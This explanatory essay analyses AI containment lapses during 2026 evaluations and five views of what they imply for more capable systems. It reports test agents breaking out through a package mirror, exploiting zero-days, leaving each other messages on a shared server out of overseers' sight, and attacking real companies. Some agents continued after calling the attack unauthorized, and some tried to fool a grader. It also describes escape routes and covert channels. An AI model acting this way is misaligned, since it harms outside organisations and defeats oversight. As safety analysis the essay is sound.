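# What today's AI containment failures imply for containing much more capable systems

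## What it means to contain an AI system

AI containment is the set of technical and organisational measures that keep an AI system from affecting anything outside a boundary its operators have chosen. These measures include firewall rules and locked-down machines, as well as deciding who reads the alarms and who has the authority to stop a test. In 2026, containment failures went from a theoretical concern to documented incidents. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models under test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. By September, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had counted four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems during tests.

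Much of what went wrong was ordinary human error, including slips, misunderstandings, poor defaults and bad decisions, and required no ingenuity from the contained system. Somebody left a network path open, many programs shared one password, and a responder looked at an alert but let the test continue. If containment today fails largely through such errors, there is some hope for containing much stronger systems, because ordinary errors have known remedies and failing to use a safeguard is not evidence that the safeguard doesn't work. But a company that makes these errors with today's systems may also make them with stronger ones, and a stronger system may be able to exploit smaller mistakes.

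### A machine that may install software but not browse

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a browser, over many steps. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new agent can find security holes in programs. It sets up an evaluation, a test that measures what a model can do or tends to do. The company gives the agent a computer on which the agent may install any programming tools the task requires but may not browse the web.

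That machine is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which the agent's actions should stay. The term comes from computer security. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a system that keeps potentially malicious software away from every system resource except those the software is authorised to use. The model often runs outside the sandbox. In the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, a program outside the sandbox takes each command the model requests and sends it into the sandbox to be run.

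AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the agent has, how well the sandbox protects its host computer, and what the sandbox can reach over the network. The test machine in the example gives the agent broad access to tools but tightly restricts network access. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), rules on outbound network access, or "egress", determine what an agent can reach and whether data can leave, even if the agent acts beyond its permissions.

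Installing software requires some egress, because packages (ready-made bundles of code) sit on public registries on the internet. One compromise is to let the test machine contact only a mirror, a server inside the company that fetches packages from those registries and passes on copies. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which some workloads could also reach web content through a centrally controlled cache. Because the mirror connects to both sides of the boundary, containment depends on every request it accepts and every address it can fetch from.

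A sandbox can fail because of a misconfiguration, which is a setting that leaves a system more open than its operators believe. For example, an engineer might open the firewall for a test and forget to close it, which lets the next agent load web pages. A sandbox can also fail because of a flaw in its software. For example, the package mirror might have a flaw that lets a malformed package request fetch any page on the internet. If the software's maker does not know of the flaw when an agent first exploits it, the flaw is a zero-day. Both kinds of failure have happened. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that a misconfigured sandbox let one of Meta's internal models reach the internet, and that OpenAI's models got out through a vulnerable package proxy.

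A competent check before the test would find the open firewall but probably not the zero-day. The distinction between the two is not entirely clear, though, because somebody also decided to connect the mirror to the internet and rely on it as a barrier. NIST's definitions partly reflect this. NIST's *misconfiguration* generally counts both software flaws and misconfigurations as vulnerabilities, and NIST's *vulnerability* also includes weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls.

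### Why the tests run with safeguards off

Developers protect publicly released models with classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous uses and block some requests, and with monitoring, which detects others. An evaluation that includes these safeguards measures the model and its protection together. Developers want to know what the model can do alone, partly because they have not yet decided how much protection it needs. OpenAI runs ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can discover and exploit security flaws, without the production classifiers to estimate the most the model can do. For the cyber tests described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had the developers' classifiers switched off and also left internet access open, since a capable human attacker would have it.

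The models in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) ran without classifiers and the usual misuse monitoring, but they kept their safety training, which shapes how the models themselves behave. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions without that training.

During an evaluation, testers give the newest model, whose abilities nobody has yet measured, a task that amounts to an attack, and they remove its filters. A customer's copy of the same model sits behind a layered defence, with several safeguards arranged so that one failure does not cause an escape. Testing removes much of that defence, so containment depends mainly on the sandbox. Anthropic says that running without the safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". AISI similarly concludes that containment should not depend on the model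 choosing to respect its boundaries.

The same tests also create reasons to loosen a sandbox, and most holes in a sandbox are there because someone had a use for them. AISI granted internet access partly so that agents could download the tools they needed. OpenAI says its network rules balanced security against utility, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. AISI had made a similar trade-off for earlier models and says it did not revisit it quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

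### The opening, the use and the response

A lapse is any event in which a contained thing crosses its boundary, or could have crossed it because a safeguard was absent or failed. A lapse can be split into three parts. The *opening* is the gap people left, such as the forgotten firewall rule on the test machine or the mirror that could reach too far. The *use* is what the contained thing did with the opening, which might be nothing, one stray page request, or a week of breaking into other computers. The *response* is how people noticed the lapse and stopped it. The detection lag is the time between a lapse and its discovery by someone able to stop it. A near miss may consist of only an opening.

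Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, build a similar separation into a formal definition. Their formula has eight parts:

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).

Here U stands for whatever is being tested, E for the model of its surroundings, B for the boundary, C for the inputs an experimenter can vary, M for the layer that measures what happens, I for the means of intervening, A for the preserved record, and R for the risk that remains. One example is a warehouse robot whose gripper handles a real load on a test stand. A guarded cell and a segmented network form the boundary. Instruments log forces and the timing of commands, and a safety relay trips if contact exceeds the permitted range. Either the guard or the relay can fail while the other still works, so someone who knows only that "the sandbox failed" does not know what to repair.

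Splitting a failure into the opening, its use and the response also helps separate human error from the ability of the contained system. Ordinary error belongs to the opening and the response, because people act at those points. The system's ability shows up first in the use, but a more capable system may also find openings that nobody knew about and finish before anyone responds. Human error can therefore explain one link in a failure but not the next. In Anthropic's July cases, the models left by an open path and needed only basic techniques, and the two victims the company could reach had noticed nothing. OpenAI's models, by contrast, exploited zero-days.

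AISI's case is hard to classify under any definition that treats the sandbox wall as the boundary. The institute had permitted internet access, and it stresses that no agent broke out of the sandbox. But the agents went beyond the limit of their task when they acted against real people and organisations, and no technical barrier marked that limit. If containment means keeping a system's effects within a chosen boundary, this was still a lapse, even though the institute had deliberately allowed the access that made it possible.

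### Viruses, hackers and systems that search

People have long experience of containing dangerous things, but the things differ in what they do about an opening.

A virus in a flask is a passive hazard. It gets out when a glove tears or a filter fails while the virus happens to be there. A worn seal that the virus never reaches is a latent flaw, a weakness that does no harm until something finds or triggers it. NIST defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger, and a virus can only trigger one.

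A hacker looks for openings, learns from failed attempts and tries again. But the hacker starts outside the system, usually without any rights on it, and the defenders' first job is to keep strangers out.

An agent in a sandbox searches as a hacker does, but it starts inside, with a command line, permission to run code and perhaps a working password for the mirror. It can get out without wanting to escape. If its task needs a file that the mirror does not hold, it may try other routes to the file, and one of those may lead out of the sandbox. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape in its three July cases. AISI attributes much of what its agents did to persistence at a hard task, aided by mistakes in how some of the tasks were set up.

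In 2026, AISI tested how much an agent called OpenClaw could learn from inside a contained environment. AISI blocked all external network access apart from internal proxies that led to language models. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out the operator's full name, built a detailed picture of part of the cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline of the team's research. AISI had told the agent to explore, so the test is evidence that it can find such information but not that it would look for it without being told to.

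Then there is the number of tries. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 evaluation runs. Take a flaw so obscure that only one run in 100,000 would find it. If the runs were independent, the chance that at least one of them found it would be

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^141,006 ≈ 0.76.

The figure is only an illustration, because real runs are not independent and many would never come near the flaw. But it shows why "very unlikely in any one test" is little reassurance for a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests.

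These differences limit how far evidence from one field applies to another. Escapes from biological laboratories are good evidence of how often trained people leave openings and how long they take to notice them, but not of how openings are exploited, because a virus does not look for them. Break-ins by hackers are relevant to that question, although the hacker had to get in first.

### From leaky programs to the confined oracle

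Lampson (1973) described an early version of this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. In his example, a customer runs someone else's program, the "service", on private data. Known techniques could stop the service from reading files it had no right to read, but it was harder to stop it from passing the customer's data back to the service's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. He noted that a customer who gets wrong answers at least has the answers as evidence, while a leak will generally leave no sign.

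Lampson's note lists ways a service can leak data. The service can write the data to a file that the service's owner can read, or send the owner a message. It can encode data in the bill for its work. It can open and close a file in a pattern, and another program can receive one bit at a time by checking whether the file is locked. It can also vary its load on the computer, which a second program can detect from the machine's performance. Lampson sorted these methods into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information.

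Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be enough to contain it, but Lampson, who called this total isolation, judged it "quite impractical". He proposed transitivity instead, which requires that any untrusted program called by a confined program also be confined. On the test machine, the agent calls the mirror, which is not confined because it reaches the internet. The operators are therefore trusting the mirror, whether or not anyone decided to.

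Making a program trustworthy in this way takes a lot of work, because every channel through which it could leak information must be listed and blocked. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify all the channels in a system of even moderate complexity, but he still thought the job feasible. He proposed letting the customer decide what goes into the legitimate and covert channels and having the operating system enforce this, by slowing the program down if necessary. A less demanding option was to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

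The program in the note doesn't have to look for a way out, because its human author could have written the trick into it. The same is true of the Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web page. NIST's glossary, in a definition from 2000, gives the applet as a widely used example of sandboxed software.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered how to contain a system that might be more intelligent than the people controlling it. They saw no strong reason to treat human intelligence as an upper limit for machines, and they thought that making a far more intelligent system safe was, in general, harder than people had expected. So they examined a restricted design, the Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. After reviewing various methods of control, they concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system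 but would still be potentially dangerous. Other writers have gone further, arguing that no confinement of such a system could hold.

In Lampson's terms, the oracle's answers are a legitimate channel, and closing it would make the oracle useless. The agents that companies tested in 2026 had many more channels: a command line, a package mirror, sometimes a shared password, and in AISI's case the open web.

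## Five views of what the lapses show

By the autumn of 2026, people who wrote about the lapses agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what followed from them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that AI safety researchers have largely seen a crisis of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. They write that cybersecurity practitioners have largely seen the lapses as the result of companies skipping basic precautions.

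People within each camp still disagree about the future. A security engineer can believe that the flaws are easy to fix but doubt that a company in a hurry will fix them. A safety researcher can expect every containment measure to fail eventually and still want the best available ones for the next two years. Most positions fall under five compatible views, and several of the people and companies below hold more than one.

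### The failures are operational and can be fixed

Anthropic made the case for optimism in its July account of three incidents. It had asked its models to break into fictional targets and told them they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, the models did have access. They found real companies, mistook them for part of the exercise and broke in. Anthropic considers this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its task and tools.

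The missing safeguards were all familiar, such as checking each network path beforehand or watching the logs while the test ran. Anthropic thinks the models probably would never have gone online if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope. It also believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what the test models did. If the lapses happened because people left out protections that work, adding them should prevent most repeats.

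In *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, an opinion piece for the technology site TechRadar, O'Brien (2026) likewise argues that the breakouts reveal "evaluation flaws, not rogue models". In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, Klonick (2026) also denies that the lesson of the Hugging Face breach is that AI went rogue, and warns that self-serving hype is steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. A reader could accept this diagnosis without expecting the right fixes to arrive soon.

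OpenAI's case fits less easily, because its models exploited zero-days. But Kapoor and Narayanan think known control methods would still have prevented the breach. OpenAI has a system that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but the company was not running it on those evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

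Someone who holds this view should expect lapses per test to fall as companies check their environments, and the remaining lapses to occur where nobody applied the fixes. They should also expect a stronger model to cause only a few more lapses than a weaker one in a well-run environment. The 2026 incidents provide little evidence for or against that last expectation, because they occurred in environments that were not well run.

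Anthropic's own wording is more guarded than this view. The company has "cautious optimism" that "this type of risk can be overcome" with tighter monitoring and controls "as well as continued investment in alignment", so it is also counting on better-behaved models. It concedes that the line between an operational failure and an alignment failure is not perfectly sharp, and one of its models, Opus 4.7, continued attacking a company after recognising that the company was real. "This type of risk" also refers to tests of present-day models in a faulty environment, so the statement does not cover a system far more capable than its testers.

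News from later in the year makes the optimistic view harder to hold. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. Such an episode need not be a lapse, so the number is a poor measure of how often containment failed. Still, so many episodes are hard to reconcile with a problem confined to a few bad settings.

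### Organisations will keep making such errors

A reader can accept Anthropic's whole diagnosis and still expect the same kinds of errors with much more capable systems. Known safeguards would have prevented many of the lapses, but rich companies with skilled staff did not apply them. The causes were organizational: schedules, handovers between firms, and warnings that never reached the people who could act on them. On this view, those causes will persist because competition does nothing to weaken them.

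Accident theorists such as Charles Perrow and Scott Sagan developed the general argument from nuclear power and nuclear weapons. The essay *Engineering a Safer World* applies the work of another accident theorist, Nancy Leveson, to AI. It treats loss of control more as an unfolding process, or even a vicious cycle, than as one decisive moment. An investigator using this approach follows causes "up the chain" from a single deployment to the monitoring around it. At OpenAI, for example, one team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not understand what had been happening, and the tests resumed. A better firewall would not have fixed the leaders' lack of understanding.

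Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out what a competent organisation would need. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, published a draft that dates from 2017. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can. In a discussion of the post, Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger quotes a MIRI strategy summary from the same year, which defines an "operationally adequate" project. Such a project has:

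- strong operational security, so that outsiders cannot get at its systems and secrets;
- research closure, the ability to keep its findings from spreading;
- trustworthy command;
- a commitment to the common good;
- a security mindset, roughly the habit of asking how a design could fail before trusting it;
- the necessary resources;
- a heavy priority on alignment work.

A project has to meet all of these conditions at once. MIRI added that the project needs a large enough lead over its rivals to spend substantial time on safety measures. A company can't buy a lead the way it can buy better security, because the lead depends on what its competitors do. In 2017 MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all the conditions.

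This is weaker support for the pessimistic view than it may seem, because the documents are consistent with companies falling short but don't show that they are bound to. MIRI was setting a standard, and it saw "various ways that projects could reach this threshold". It also made its judgment of existing projects nine years before the lapses.

Other writers blame the race to build AGI. In *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who once worked among engineers building missile guidance systems, replies to a critic of people who worry about extinction. He sees some truth in the criticism but redirects it at OpenAI and the other groups racing to build AGI. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) finds deep flaws in the leading companies' cybersecurity practices and in the regulation that governs them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are otherwise fairly hopeful,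 admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

Huxiu's *从OpenAI到Meta的连续“失控”* ("Successive losses of control, from OpenAI to Meta", 2026) is an updated version of an article by the legal commentator Zhang Ying, who blames competition between companies. Zhang predicted on 28 July that incidents like OpenAI's, or worse, would break out on a large scale. Eight days later, Meta confirmed that one of its models had got into another company's systems during a test, and Huxiu's editor added a note calling the prediction fulfilled. But Meta's test ran at Irregular, a contractor Anthropic had also used, and a Meta spokesperson described the problem as identical to Anthropic's. A fault in Irregular's test environment may explain both disclosures, and Meta's lapse may have happened before Zhang made the prediction. The case is better evidence of how far one supplier's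 error can spread than of companies making the same error independently.

If organisational pressure is the main cause, lapses should continue, and their rate should depend more on haste and the number of tests than on the quality of available security tools. The same failings should recur in new technical forms, including at companies that have publicly fixed the previous lapse. It would be strong evidence against this view if companies kept up their pace and kept looking for lapses, but had no serious ones for a few years.

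### The lapses are a floor

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made the general case for pessimism in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train a model on enormous amounts of data until it performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and understand little of what the training has produced. Developers therefore can't choose precisely what the finished system will pursue, and its aims will probably differ from the ones they wanted. That difference is a nuisance in a weak system, but a system much better than people at planning, science and persuasion would have reason to prevent humans from interfering with its aims, and would be able to do so.

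Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody needs to know how a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, would defeat humanity to expect that it would. A beginner who plays a chess champion can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. They also argue that engineers cannot rely on trial and error, because they have to succeed with the first system strong enough to defeat them. Whatever engineers learn before that point comes from weaker systems, which may differ in ways that matter. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die, and that governments should stop the attempt.

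The book appeared before the lapses of 2026, and its argument does not depend on them. But it suggests a way to read them. Take one sandbox, and let R(w) be the set of ways out that a weak system can find and use, and R(s) the same set for a strong system. If the strong system can do everything that the weak one can, then

R(w) ⊆ R(s).

A stronger agent in the same sandbox could use every route that agents took in 2026, along with others. Some of the others are easy to imagine, such as persuading an engineer to open a connection. People who hold this view add that humans cannot list them all, because the ones they miss are those that take more ability to find. The 2026 record therefore gives only a lower limit on what a strong system could do.

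If defences and behaviour stay the same, today's lapses show the minimum to expect from a stronger system, because it can use every escape route a weaker one can. But defenders can remove a route for both systems by closing a port or disconnecting a server, so a strong system in a better sandbox may have fewer routes than the weak one had before. A system that can leave may also decline to. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that neither defences nor behaviour can be trusted to improve fast enough, but that answer depends on the rest of their argument.

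In *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks whether the AI would have deceived Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way to get the answers. He notes that OpenAI presumably threw out its test results once it discovered the cheating, and he wonders how a smarter version of the AI would have acted. He also asks how many similar cases nobody knows about. If there are any, the known cases are only a minimum count.

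Critics often complain that arguments like these give the future system magical powers. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that sceptics used to say the same about billions of dollars' worth of computing power and about scaling AI up a thousandfold, and that companies then got the computing power by ordinary means. This is a fair reason not to dismiss an ability just because it sounds fantastic. It doesn't show that any particular ability will arrive, or that one would let a system escape from a computer with no network connection.

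Some of these writers argue that containment is impossible, citing an undecidability theorem that limits what any program can determine about another. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that nothing about the problem is impossible in principle, and that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would probably allow people to build an aligned superintelligence in six months, but that people have no equivalent of that textbook now. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, doubts that anyone can control a superintelligence indefinitely, but he proposed a confinement protocol in 2012 because it might delay the harm.

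Yudkowsky thus holds this view and also believes that existing organisations are inadequate, but he considers the technical difficulty decisive. He thinks that even a vastly better social situation would not be enough to prevent catastrophe. Someone who expects the main danger to come from careless companies should find a careful company much more encouraging than he would.

If today's lapses are the minimum to expect from more capable systems, each generation of models should find ways out that were not on the previous generation's checklist, and a growing share of these should surprise the sandbox's designers. The central prediction, about a system strong enough to win outright, can't be tested safely, so the evidence will always come from weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares have explained why success with those would not reassure them.

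### Containment works for a while, as one layer among several

A sandbox that an agent can escape may still be worth having, just as a lock that takes a burglar an hour to pick is useful if the police arrive in twenty minutes. The sandbox slows the agent down and forces it to take more steps, which gives monitors more chances to notice. The delay shrinks as systems become more capable, and at some point it may be too short to matter. Until then, developers can use contained systems for research, including research into safer systems.

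The case for layers rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose that an agent has to get past three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, the agent gets past all three with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one time in a thousand. But if all three depend on the same server, and the agent gains control of that server one time in ten, the answer goes back to one in ten. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. A stronger agent may be better at finding such weaknesses, so the benefit of adding layers can shrink as capability grows even if nobody removes a layer.

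OpenAI accepts much of this in its August statement. It says it is building its network controls so that no single compromise gives access to the internet or to other internal networks. It wants monitoring, alignment and security to stay ahead of the risks, "including pacing capabilities when needed", and it calls the July incident a "warning shot". Those plans make sense if containment has to keep up with capability, but OpenAI does not say that containment will eventually stop working; that is an inference. OpenAI also blames misaligned behaviour at length, so it belongs as well with those who care most about what the system tries to do.

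Detection could be the first layer of containment to fail. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026), of the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities, and that people can't contain or control what they can't see. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) had already discussed the warning signs of lost control in *AI Loss of Control Risk* in February, before the July incident. Verma's argument explains why a sandbox might be useful for only a limited time, since a delay helps only if somebody notices what is happening. It doesn't show that the limit is near, or that better detection couldn't push it back.

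Dan Lahav, the head of Irregular, made a similar point to the news agency AFP in July, saying that the risk can be managed but that systems become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful. They are "cautiously optimistic" that AI control, their term for security measures designed for agents, can keep pace with capabilities, given the right investment and policy. They don't regard it as a solved problem, and without that investment they expect people to lose the ability to control agents as the agents improve. Their disagreement with the people above is mostly about how likely those conditions are to be met.

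People who hold this view should expect well-built containment to work for some generations of models and then fail more often, even where operators make few mistakes. They should also expect detection to become slower before containment itself fails. The view is hard to test because almost nobody names the level of capability at which the change will come, so both a long run of success and a sudden failure are consistent with it.

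### What matters most is whether the system tries to get out

People who put alignment first start from the idea that a gap in containment is dangerous only if the system uses it. Operators will always leave some gaps, and a strong system will find more, so the outcome depends on what the system does next. A mediocre sandbox is enough for a system that reliably stops at the edge of its task, but a system that treats the boundary as an obstacle will keep testing even a very good sandbox until it finds a way out.

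Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, which tests the cybersecurity of AI models, took this position within days of OpenAI's disclosure. In the AFP story, published by ChinaTechNews as *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026), he said that the models had understood that OpenAI did not want them to break out and hack another company, "but they did it anyway". He also thought the model had escaped before it had any plan for using the internet, which he considered almost predictable because more freedom helps a system pursue nearly any goal.

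OpenAI published its investigation a month after he spoke, and it partly supports him. In its reasoning, one agent called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" but continued anyway, and some agents began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group rather than to their own task. But others discovered what the group was doing and refused to join. OpenAI traces the behaviour to habits that training had encouraged, such as cheating on tasks and persisting when a task seemed impossible.

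Anthropic's three incidents come closest to a comparison, because all three models had an open path to the internet. Opus 4.7 continued after it recognised that its target was real. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but persuaded itself that it was not. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it had already broken in. The models differed in what they did once they had access, as people who put alignment first would expect. Anthropic itself is cautious about drawing conclusions, because there was only one incident per model and the three tasks were different.

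This does not settle whether alignment should come first. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier claim that control without alignment is enough to mitigate the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan have since written that alignment alone is not enough to prevent such incidents, and that extra money will probably do more good if spent on control. These positions are compatible in the short run. A company could get the most from its next million dollars by monitoring its sandboxes and still need alignment for systems that no one can monitor effectively.

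Commentators often hold several of these views at once. Ladish also expects prevention to "get harder, not easier" because models will get better at hiding their behaviour, which is close to the view that the lapses are a floor. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, calls OpenAI's lapse a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure" in addition to the misalignment.

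If motive matters most, the harm from a given opening should depend more on how developers trained the model than on how good the sandbox was. This is hard to check from the number of reported incidents alone, because that number would fall whether models behaved better or became better at concealing their lapses.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to a few cruxes, points on which a change of mind would change the conclusion. A rough formula helps to keep them apart. The expected number of harmful lapses in a year is about

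N × p × u × d,

where N is the number of runs, p the chance that a run contains an opening, u the chance that the agent finds the opening and does harm with it, and d the chance that nobody stops it in time. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500, a model broke into a real organisation. If the company made such runs ten times rarer and carried out ten times as many tests, it should expect six again. The formula treats all lapses as equally bad, though, and Yudkowsky and Soares would object that one lapse by a strong enough system is one too many.

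**How ordinary the failures were.** The optimistic reading depends on whether a competent check would find most openings. Anthropic's and Meta's cases began with misconfigurations, so a count of incidents favours this reading. Someone who gives more weight to the most elaborate case, in which OpenAI's agents chained together several zero-days, will be less sure.

**Whether organisations can make lapses rare** is a question about p and d. A rise or fall in reported lapses would be weak evidence by itself, because companies that search harder will find more even while their security improves. Anthropic, for example, started its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. A useful comparison has to hold the amount of searching constant.

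**How capability changes the effect of a small error.** Today's agent may ignore a stray password that a stronger one would combine with two other minor flaws. If u rises gradually, operators will see modest accidents first and can learn from them. Kapoor and Narayanan think this happened in 2026, when the behaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the lessons from weak systems to stop applying when they are most needed.

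**AI defenders and better-behaved models might offset that.** Defenders can use the same ability to find escape routes first, and OpenAI plans to have its models test its isolation continuously. That could lower p. But defenders also have to repair what they find, and an agent needs only one route they missed. Kapoor and Narayanan think stronger agents could plausibly upset the balance between attack and defence, but say nobody can be certain yet. Better alignment would lower u directly, unless Ladish is right that models are instead getting better at hiding misbehaviour.

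**Whether there is time.** People who agree on everything else can still disagree about how much time there is. Someone who expects much stronger systems in ten years can wait for companies to learn from a series of small accidents, while someone who expects them in one has to ask which safeguards are ready now. How fast systems improve is partly a choice. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reported in its newsletter that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked for the "tools" to slow down. In August OpenAI was keeping its largest planned training run of one type on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, and by late September, according to Parekh, it had paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July.

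## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face breach is the hardest of the 2026 lapses to classify because ordinary mistakes alternate with technical ingenuity throughout. It unfolded over ten weeks. Agents in training at OpenAI began leaving each other messages on 12 May, later agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

### A missing file and a message board

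The way out was through OpenAI's package mirror, an internet-connected server that ran JFrog's Artifactory. OpenAI gave many of its research workloads the same Artifactory credential, so agents it wanted to keep apart in separate sandboxes shared a server and a login.

On 8 May, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent an impossible task: it depended on files in Google Drive, and the agent had no internet access. After a long search for another route, the agent tried to reach outside material through Artifactory. The attempt failed but left a stray file on the server. OpenAI's event log lists an earlier stray file, from 20 April.

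Four days later, an agent in another run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this one and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. The shared login already let the agents read and write there, so they didn't have to break anything to build it.

On 26 May, agents reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information from the board. The same day, agents in an unrelated run got online through the web cache, a service that OpenAI provided for controlled browsing. They found six Hugging Face access tokens (passwords for programs) that users had exposed publicly, and used them to create a repository and a small relay program on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no link between this episode and the July attack.

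Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access, but training continued. OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" research model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which was compiled from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. That model, which later drove most of the attack, trained while the board was in use and the route to the internet was open.

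OpenAI later found that agents probed their surroundings increasingly often during one of the training runs behind this model, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. A lapse that nobody fixed in May could therefore have helped teach a model the habits that led to the next lapse. The evidence is suggestive at best, because training contained other broken tasks and shortcuts, and OpenAI has not separated their effects from the board's.

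### The warnings

On 26 June, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a public benchmark of hacking skill, used a previously unknown flaw to make themselves administrators of Artifactory. The next day, a Saturday, a monitoring tool flagged activity in the research network. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop, and OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. The agents kept their access for another week, until their traffic overloaded the server late on 4 July.

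The response on 5 July was more thorough. Responders found an unauthorised user account on Artifactory, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days they removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to JFrog. A rebuilt server without the agents' messages went online early on 6 July. Later that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

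The responders repaired the server, which would have been a reasonable response to a stranger who had broken in through one flaw, but they did not understand what the agents had been doing with it. Two groups inside OpenAI had already seen the message board by then, the team in late May and the responders on 27 June. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant.

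The two documents OpenAI published on 26 August differ on how bad this was. OpenAI wrote in the summary that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but in the technical report that they "could have", which allows for the view that nobody made a mistake. According to both documents, people at the company already knew what the July leaders did not.

### Five days in July

OpenAI let three outside researchers study what happened after the restart: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their report, reconstructs what the agents did from their messages and transcripts.

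The new ExploitGym runs involved tens of thousands of agents. The earliest run in the investigators' data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI's log, an agent reached a public website through the rebuilt server at 00:06 the next day, so the repaired barrier held for about three hours of testing.

Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave messages on Artifactory without the old shared credential, and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this message board.

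An ExploitGym task asks an agent to exploit a specified flaw in a program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting anything. But they had read the research paper that describes the test, and they took it to mean that a grader would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the grader. According to Wijk and colleagues, this work led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find records showing how the grader operated.

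This differs from the first public explanation. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been trying to get the test solutions. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand or reach the grader, and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and the two motives often overlapped.

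The grader that the agents expected did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting what they already had, without attacking another company.

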